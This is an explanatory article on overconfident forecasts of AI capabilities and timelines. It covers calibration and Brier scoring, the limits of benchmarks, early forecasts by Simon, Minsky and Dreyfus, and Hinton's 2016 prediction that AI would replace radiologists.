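# Overconfident forecasts of AI capabilities and timelines

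## What overconfidence means in a forecast about AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) state what machines will be able to do, and often by what year. People have made them since the field began in the 1950s, and governments, companies and researchers now plan around them. A forecast is overconfident when the forecaster claims more certainty than the evidence supports, whether the forecast is optimistic or pessimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but by 1985 they could not. In 2022 the participants in a forecasting tournament gave AI only a small chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems achieved it in July 2025. Both forecasts left little room for what happened, though Simon overestimated the pace of progress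 and the tournament participants underestimated it.

### Errors of direction and errors of width

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability. It is most useful when it spreads probability over many years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. The 90 percent interval is the range of years that the forecaster thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the true year.

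Suppose two people both give 2040 as their median date for some milestone. The first gives a 90 percent interval of 2036 to 2044, and the second gives one of 2028 to 2075. The milestone arrives in 2031. Both medians were nine years too late, but only the first person's interval was also too narrow to include 2031. Many AI forecasts give only a single year, so readers can't tell how surprised the forecaster would be by a date ten years off.

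Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent happen. Checking this takes a series of forecasts, and weather forecasters were among the first to have one. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. When the stated chance of rain was 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time.

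The same paper introduced the measure that now bears Brier's name. For a yes-or-no event, the usual modern version is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Someone who says 90 percent for an event that fails scores 0.9² = 0.81, and someone who says 60 percent scores 0.36. Had the event happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.16. Going from 60 to 90 percent therefore saves 0.15 when the forecaster is right and costs an extra 0.45 when he is wrong, so it pays only if the real chance of the event is above 75 percent. A person who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25 each time. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.)

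Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating in either direction makes the average score worse. Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game, and he wrote that anyone who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

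### What a miss can prove

A calibrated forecaster who says 90 percent is wrong one time in ten, so a single miss does not prove overconfidence. It is still evidence of overconfidence, and the evidence is stronger when the forecast is more extreme. Suppose half of the people who say 90 percent are calibrated and the other half are right only half the time. The second group misses five times as often, so after one miss the odds that a forecaster belongs to it rise from even to five to one. If the stated figure had been 99 percent, the odds would rise to fifty to one.

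A string of misses is much stronger evidence of overconfidence than a single miss if the questions are independent. A calibrated forecaster who says 90 percent on each of ten independent questions will miss five or more of them about once in 600 such series. But questions about AI are rarely independent. Someone who doubted in 2020 that language models (systems that learn to predict text) would keep improving as they got larger might have bet against progress in law, programming, medicine and mathematics, and then lost all four bets for the same reason. If one cause settles all ten questions, the forecaster is as likely to miss all ten as to miss any one of them.

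The same caution applies to groups of forecasters. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Fifty forecasters who read one another's work should therefore count as fewer than fifty independent opinions. Language models drafted most of the report, which comes from the research organisation RAND, and researchers then checked it.

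Sarma and colleagues worry more about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though each forecast defines it differently. When they wrote, in early 2026, AGI had not arrived, so nobody could score a forecast of its arrival against the event. Forecasters who are well calibrated on short questions with clear criteria might not be well calibrated on AGI. AI researchers know the subject but mostly lack training in forecasting. Superforecasters, people selected for a record of accurate predictions on mostly short-range political and economic questions, are skilled at forecasting but mostly lack expertise in AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which group deserves more weight.

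### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean at least three things, which Moore and Healy distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is thinking that one's own performance or chance of success is better than it is, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is falsely believing that one is better than others, as when a student thinks she came top of a class in which half the others beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and give a 90 percent interval. Those intervals contain the right answer less than half the time.

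Overestimation and overplacement depend on how hard the task is. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own results but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision is more persistent. Some ways of asking the question reduce it, but Moore and Healy found that these variations did not lead people to give ranges that were too wide.

All three can occur in forecasts about AI. A company may overestimate the chance that its next system will succeed, and a forecaster with no record may believe that he predicts better than his rivals. Overprecision is the most relevant of the three because a range can be too narrow whether the forecaster expects too much progress or too little, so the term covers both Simon and the doubters of 2022. Most of the evidence for overprecision comes from quiz questions with known answers, such as the one about the Nile, so applying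 it to forecasts about the 2030s is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Experience may not teach forecasters to stop giving ranges that are too narrow. In the three studies reported in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) asked people how confident they were, told them whether they had been right, and asked how surprised they felt. More confident people were more surprised to be wrong, but this pattern did not hold when participants expressed their confidence as an interval. If forecasters are less surprised than they should be when a narrow range misses, they have less reason to widen the next one.

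### Why evidence about capability is incomplete

Even a forecaster with good habits has to know what AI can do today, which is surprisingly hard to establish. People mainly measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A system's capability is what it can do under good conditions, and any one benchmark may show only part of it.

One reason is that a benchmark contains few tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, treats the questions in each as a sample from a much larger set that the designers could have asked. The sample is often lopsided. AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a score on them would not predict how a system handles larger numbers. Only 16 percent of the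 benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a system gets 80 of 100 randomly drawn questions right, its score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a two-point lead on a test of that size may be due to chance.

The questions may also have leaked into the training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) calls this contamination and explains that a model can then reach unrealistic scores from memory. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57 percent of the time. This result raises suspicion of a leak but does not prove it.

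MMLU also illustrates saturation, which happens when the best systems score so high that a benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish them. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, close to human experts' score of about 90 percent. Many later models scored in the high 80s. The test may just have too little room left to measure further improvement, even though the scores look like a halt in progress on a chart.

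The tested skill may also not be the one that matters. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability the test is meant to measure. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses grade-school word problems and counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the key. A system can do well on those problems without being good at mathematics in general, and Kearns notes studies in which merely changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and only about half came with any evidence of construct validity.

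Contamination makes a system look better than it is. The next problem, elicitation, usually works the other way.

### One system with two scores

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and settings that testers use to bring out what a system can do. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions it needs with a human baseline.

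According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

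The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At the "max" setting the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 percent, and at "high" they were 54.8 and 99.9 percent. At equal effort, the change of harness raised the score by 36 to 45 points. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter.

Some weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized the official harness for discarding the model's reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest a similar effect.

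Press coverage then mixed the two setups. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch story compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase.

Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Anyone who had bet that no system would pass 90 percent by September 2026 would have won under one harness and lost under the other, so a forecast about a benchmark needs to specify the setup as well as the score. ARC Prize does not claim that either score shows Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended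 goals, unlike the real world.

### Other ways of tracking progress

Researchers and investors also follow AI by other means, each with gaps of its own.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | The difference AI makes to people's work when chance decides who may use it | Systems released since the trial began, and tasks outside it |
| Combined indices | A general level of performance across many benchmarks | Uneven skills, and faults that the benchmarks share |
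| Revenue | What customers pay for AI | Free use, and whether the buyers gain anything |
| Adoption | How many people or firms use AI | How much they use it, and for what |
| Expert judgement | What informed people expect, including on matters that no test covers | A track record on AGI, and independence from one another |

A controlled trial comes closest to showing how AI affects people's work, but its result covers only the tasks tested. In a 2023 field experiment described by Sarma and colleagues, management consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the system's capabilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. An average across both kinds of task would have hidden the difference.

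Combining benchmarks into an index reduces the effect of any one bad benchmark, but it is not always clear what the index measures. When Kearns applied a standard statistical model of human abilities to a large collection of test results, the dominant factor seemed to him to be a proxy for model size. Adoption can also grow much faster than economic effects. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, but research on the Danish labour market found minimal effects through early 2024.

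Forecasting is easiest when one scale measures both the machines and the target. Chess has such a scale, because its rating system works for both people and programs. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake the world's best player in 1997. Most earlier forecasters had tried to predict machine intelligence in general, for which Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of no such measure.

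## Forecasts of 1957 to 1970 that machines would soon match people

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the forecast. Simon presented the forecast in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, in a lecture he wrote with Newell and that was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They also predicted that by 1967 a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about programs.

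### What the programs of the time could do

Simon and Newell could point to existing programs, which are listed in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post that quotes the lecture at length. The most impressive was their own Logic Theorist, written with J. C. Shaw, which found proofs of theorems instead of checking proofs that people supplied. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising options without guaranteeing success. Another program learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, and one played a fair game of checkers. They could report only that several computers had been programmed with the rudiments of chess. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

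Newell, Shaw and Simon followed the Logic Theorist with the General Problem Solver, which compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. This procedure worked on several kinds of puzzle. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that the General Problem Solver might remove some of the restrictions on earlier programs, which rivalled people only in narrow areas. One of those programs proved theorems in plane geometry at about the same pace as Brooklyn high school students, and made similar errors.

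The chess forecast came true thirty years late and by a different method. The program that Simon, Newell and Shaw described in 1958 imitated the way people consider only a few moves, while later, stronger programs relied on massive computing power, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. On Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, one person who knew chess well and had read about the early program recalls laughing at the forecast, though people tend to remember their doubts more readily when they proved right.

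The forecasts about theorems and music have no clear date of success, because someone has to decide which theorems are important and which critics count. In 1957 Simon could already cite a "competent judge" who found a computer's music aesthetically interesting. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* notes that old forecasts are often too imprecise to score. Such imprecision also leaves the forecaster room to claim success. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, although the chess prediction had missed its ten-year deadline.

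### Claims about all human work

Simon's best-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Many writers date it to 1965. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980 rather than 1985. He also doubts that Simon meant machines with general human-level intelligence, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

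But comparative advantage does little to soften Simon's technical claim. It explains how people could keep jobs that machines were able to do, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave the typing to him. Simon's sentence was about what machines would be able to do, and on that reading it was wrong in 1980 and is still wrong in 2026.

Marvin Minsky of MIT, another founder of the field, was more careful at first. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence within our lifetime. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He cited machines that learned to play games, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and AI was not solved by then.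 Minsky had changed his tone long before then. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him in 1982 calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken.

The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article, quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It reported that other researchers thought this a little wishful and asked for fifteen years. The eight-year and fifteen-year deadlines passed in 1978 and 1985 without any such machine.

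Minsky denied the quotation soon after it appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". There is good reason to believe him. Muehlhauser quotes Bert Raphael, who worked on the Stanford robot Shakey, as saying that Darrach described demonstrations he never saw, since the team was changing computers throughout his visit. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and instructions, could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky recalled that in those days he expected a machine in "four to four hundred years", but this has weaker support, because the earliest trace of it that Muehlhauser found is from 1981. The 1967 statement is much safer to quote because it is in Minsky's own book.

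The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within a century, would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until 1972 to 1989. In 1970 he estimated that a machine that would far surpass every human intellect would arrive in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Both ranges have passed. Good gave no probability for either, so he may not have meant them as 90 percent intervals, but they were narrow for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

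### From small successes to a date

These forecasters reasoned from examples because they had no measured trend towards general intelligence to extend. Computers could already do some things that take intelligence in people, such as proving theorems. The forecasters assumed that other intelligent activities were more complicated but not different in kind, so that a program for running a company would need better heuristics, more memory and more speed, but no new principle. Computers were quickly gaining memory and speed. The forecasters therefore saw the early programs as a substantial part of the work and thought a decade or two would be enough for the rest.

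The forecasts depended mostly on an assumption that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) identified in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that intelligent activities "differ only in their degree of complexity". Work on chess encouraged this assumption. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers of the time believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have the core of human intellect. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

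Past progress can show how fast a field is moving, but predicting a date also requires knowing how much work remains, and the early programs didn't show that. One reason is that the number of sequences a program may have to search grows much faster than the number of options at each step. A program that has three options at each step and looks ten steps ahead faces 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, possible sequences. With thirty options at each step, the number is 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion. Heuristics can reduce this number, but rules that work on a small puzzle may not reduce it nearly enough on a large one.

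The other reason is that the programmer had already done much of the work before the program started. In a logic problem, the programmer states every relevant fact and every permitted move. Simon and Newell knew that most decisions are not like this. They pointed out that an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is searching for words, not numbers, and that someone evaluating an educational system has only a vague goal to measure it against. They believed that heuristic programs had begun to handle such decisions, but most of their examples were problems that people had already made precise.

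Some of their colleagues could see why the gap might be wide. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser as writing that the basis on which a person classifies what he sees is often "unknown even to himself". If nobody can state the rules, a programmer cannot write them into a program. Selfridge co-wrote the letter-reading program that Simon had cited as evidence in 1957.

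Danny Hillis's experience in the 1970s fitted this diagnosis. When he visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, it was growing explosively, and he wondered if general intelligence might be near. He recalled that by the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that", and their methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

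### Dreyfus's objection and his own forecasts

This mistake is now called the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who noticed in the 1960s that AI researchers treated success at the first step as if it guaranteed success at the last. Dreyfus compares them to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going.

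Dreyfus's objection that early progress need not lead to the final goal explains well why the early forecasts failed. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 paper to be poor, but after reading it he judged its criticisms of the AI of the day largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he read it knowing how the next fifty years went. However, early progress does sometimes lead to the goal. The programs that could play rudimentary chess in 1957 were early members of a line that ended with Deep Blue, and nobody could have told from the objection alone that chess would take forty years and general intelligence longer. Dreyfus could show that the forecasters lacked grounds for their dates, but he could not show when machines would match people, or that they never would.

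In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and claimed that only two of them could be programmed. He argued that the other two depended on human abilities such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the accidental. Significant progress on those two, he said, would require "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only prototype was the human brain.

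Whether he was right depends on what he meant by a computer. Muehlhauser reads him as attacking digital computers programmed with the methods of the 1960s, in which people wrote the rules by hand. On that reading he was mostly right, since the systems that now cope with ambiguous language learned to do so from data. But the sentence about a different sort of computer is about machines as well as methods. Read literally, it was wrong, because today's language models run on digital computers.

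Dreyfus's more specific claims did badly. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reports that Dreyfus did not think a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Engineers have since built arms that play it against people. Papert also ridicules Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Papert was hostile to Dreyfus, who protested that he had never said a computer would never play chess. But Dreyfus did lose a game to Mac Hack, an MIT chess program of the 1960s.

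Dreyfus soundly argued that early success did not show that machines would soon match people. But he also extrapolated too far from early results when he treated the difficulties of the 1960s as a guide to what computers could not do.

### What collections of predictions show

A few famous quotations may not be typical, so researchers have tried to collect AI forecasts systematically. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median answer if the source was a survey. This makes the forecasts easy to compare but discards their ranges, so the data can show how widely the dates varied but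 not whether each forecaster was too sure of their own date.

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Many predictions still clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 (34 percent) of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert and 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. One explanation they discuss is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off to embarrass him during his career. They call the cluster weak evidence for this, and it fits other explanations too. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern, but the sample is small and could include only forecasts with early enough dates.

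Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the public data had no column for expertise. The column they appear to have used recorded whether a forecaster's argument rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the data by type of forecaster.

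| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differed a good deal, and people trying to build AGI were the most likely to name a date 10 to 25 years away. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages matter less than how the groups rank.

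Armstrong and Sotala used the same database to test the Maes-Garreau law, a half-joking claim that people predict a great technology will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The writer Kevin Kelly named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes, who had noticed the pattern among colleagues at MIT, and the author Joel Garreau. For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 (22 percent) fell within five years of that date, so the data did not support the law.

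### Whose forecasts get recorded

Even a careful analysis of published forecasts is biased by who publishes them. People who think AI is close have more reason to enter the field and to announce a date. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that drawing on people selected for optimism makes the median predicted date about two decades earlier, and that using voluntary statements instead of surveys makes it up to a decade earlier. These are rough judgements, but shifts of that size are as long as the time many forecasts allowed for AI to arrive.

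Muehlhauser also found that the forecasts in an edited version of the database were not independent, because many of the forecasters knew or read one another. Of the 65 individual forecasts, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

Some people in the 1960s doubted that machines would soon match people but gave no date of their own. Most early papers in the field contain no forecast of how fast it would advance. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky offered some optimistic bets at a 1961 discussion, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate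 that machines would not do much military thinking alone before 1980, fifteen years after he expected people and computers to be working closely together. He added that the fifteen years "may be 10 or 500", a much wider range than Good's.

The best evidence of what the field as a whole believed is a survey that Donald Michie reported in 1973, in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, which was too early, but the largest group, whose answer is rarely quoted, was right.

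This record is a good reason to distrust an early date that rests on a few impressive demonstrations, especially when it comes from someone who is building the technology. It does not prove that later forecasts are wrong. Whether human-level AI first arrives in 2030 or 2300, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, so a long list of failed forecasts is to be expected either way.

Dismissing every later optimist can also be a mistake. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews regrets having thought it a bad bet when people he writes about staked their careers on AI becoming hugely important. A few successful careers are no more representative than a few failed forecasts, but they are a reason to check what evidence a new forecaster has, including evidence of how much progress is still needed. That can be hard to judge even within one profession, as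 with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would soon replace radiologists.

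## The 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto computer scientist, did much of the early work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. On 27 October 2016, he spoke at a conference in Toronto held by Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He said it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. His one hedge, quoted in The New Republic, was "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016, but still too few to fill its vacancies.

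Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. His reason, as the trade site DOTmed quoted it from the video, was that deep learning would "get a lot more experience". Zhang (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov Panel Summary*, calls the remark a joke that Hinton often made. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers extraordinary confidence and no pushback from the other speakers. Hinton evidently meant it, because he repeated the forecast of five years, perhaps ten, to Mukherjee (2017) for the *New Yorker* article *AI versus MD*.

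### What Hinton had seen

Hinton had good reason to expect machines to become very good at recognizing images. In 2012 two of his students entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-classification contest, and he told WNYC Studios, in *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, that they did "much better than the existing technology". In June 2015 a team led by Sebastian Thrun tested a network on about 14,000 images of skin conditions. It put 72 percent in the right category, compared with 66 percent for two dermatologists. These figures come from Mukherjee's article, which IDWick (2017) quoted at length on a radiologists' forum in *Interesting New Yorker article about Deep-Learning, Medicine and Radiology*. It isn't clear whether Hinton knew of the skin results when he spoke, but they fit what he told Mukherjee, that deep learning would solve any classification problem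 with enough data.

The advice to stop training radiologists depends on more than that principle. Reading scans also has to be a classification problem of this kind and make up most of a radiologist's job, hospitals have to be able to let software read scans alone, and the number of scans can't grow much. Gans points out that Hinton was an expert on what AI could learn to diagnose, but that his advice depended on many things outside his field.

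His forecast therefore contains three claims that can be judged separately: that AI would read at least some scans better than radiologists, that it would do so within five to ten years, and that people should stop training radiologists.

### Whether AI reads scans better, and by when

One year after the conference, a Stanford team announced that its software detected pneumonia better than radiologists. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and compared it with four radiologists on 420 others. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged patients who have the disease) with recall (the share of patients with the disease who are flagged). CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best radiologist scored 0.442.

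The test had no independent record of who had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader against the other readers' labels, so a radiologist's score depended on agreement with three colleagues and with CheXNet. The radiologists saw only frontal X-rays, without patient histories, although up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses need a side view. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the test could not measure how well CheXNet would read another hospital's X-rays.

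Hinton's five years ended in October 2021. A few months later, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues tested a commercial program on ten mock versions of one part of the British qualifying exam for radiologists (*Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, 2022). Each mock exam had 30 X-rays and a pass mark of 27. The program could not interpret 41 of the 300 images. With those left out, it got 79.5 percent right and passed two exams, while the average newly qualified radiologist got 84.8 percent right and passed four. With the 41 images counted as wrong, the program would have scored 68.7 percent and passed none. However, it correctly read half of the 20 X-rays that most radiologists misread, and it came first among 27 candidates on one exam. The study tested only one product, but the researchers chose it because no other on the market could read both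 chest and bone X-rays.

The strongest evidence in Hinton's favour comes from breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that double reading or to reading with AI support. According to Lund University, the software used a risk score to send each mammogram to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The medical reference service epocrates reports that screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, and that healthy women were equally likely to get the all-clear in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 with double reading (HealthDay, 2026). AI support also cut the reading workload by 44 percent. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes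 a study of 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme, in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial shows that software can do much of the second reader's work, but not that it can outperform radiologists on its own. Hinton's forecast was roughly right within ten years for some kinds of scan. For radiologists' reading in general, it was wrong at five years, and the trials do not support it at ten.

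### The advice to stop training

The advice did much worse. In 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, 4 percent more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that the number of active radiologists in the country had grown by about 10 percent in ten years and that there was still "a huge shortage". At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, the number rose by 55 percent after 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

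Estimates of radiologists' average pay in 2025 range from $520,000 (Mousa) to $571,000 (Fortune). Mousa's figure is 48 percent higher than average pay in 2015, though part of the increase is inflation. US government statisticians expect radiology employment to grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers*).

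Bad advice about training takes a long time to correct. The doctor who wrote the New Republic article was a third-year college student when Hinton spoke, and was still in the second year of specialist training when the article came out about eight years later. If programmes had closed in 2016, they could not have produced the missing radiologists quickly once the error became clear. Hinton hedged the date of his forecast but not his advice, which needed much more certainty because training too many doctors wastes money, while training none leaves patients waiting for years.

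### Why the test scores did not carry over to the job

Eadicicco reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved are for radiology. But Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19 percent of respondents who had begun trying or using it reported a high degree of success.

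Most of these products look for one finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules on a chest CT. About 60 percent of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. Accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, which may use different equipment or record cases differently. Of the models in 2024 whose developers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

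Hospitals had already learned this from an earlier generation of software. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after it did well in trials, and by 2010 American clinics used it for about 74 percent of mammograms. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics and found that clinics that adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies but detected no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent. Many seemed to take a missing prompt as a sign that the film was clear. This record was available in 2016 and was a reason to doubt that test results would hold up in clinics. It was a weaker reason than it looks, because the old programs followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, and the MASAI results suggest that this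 difference matters.

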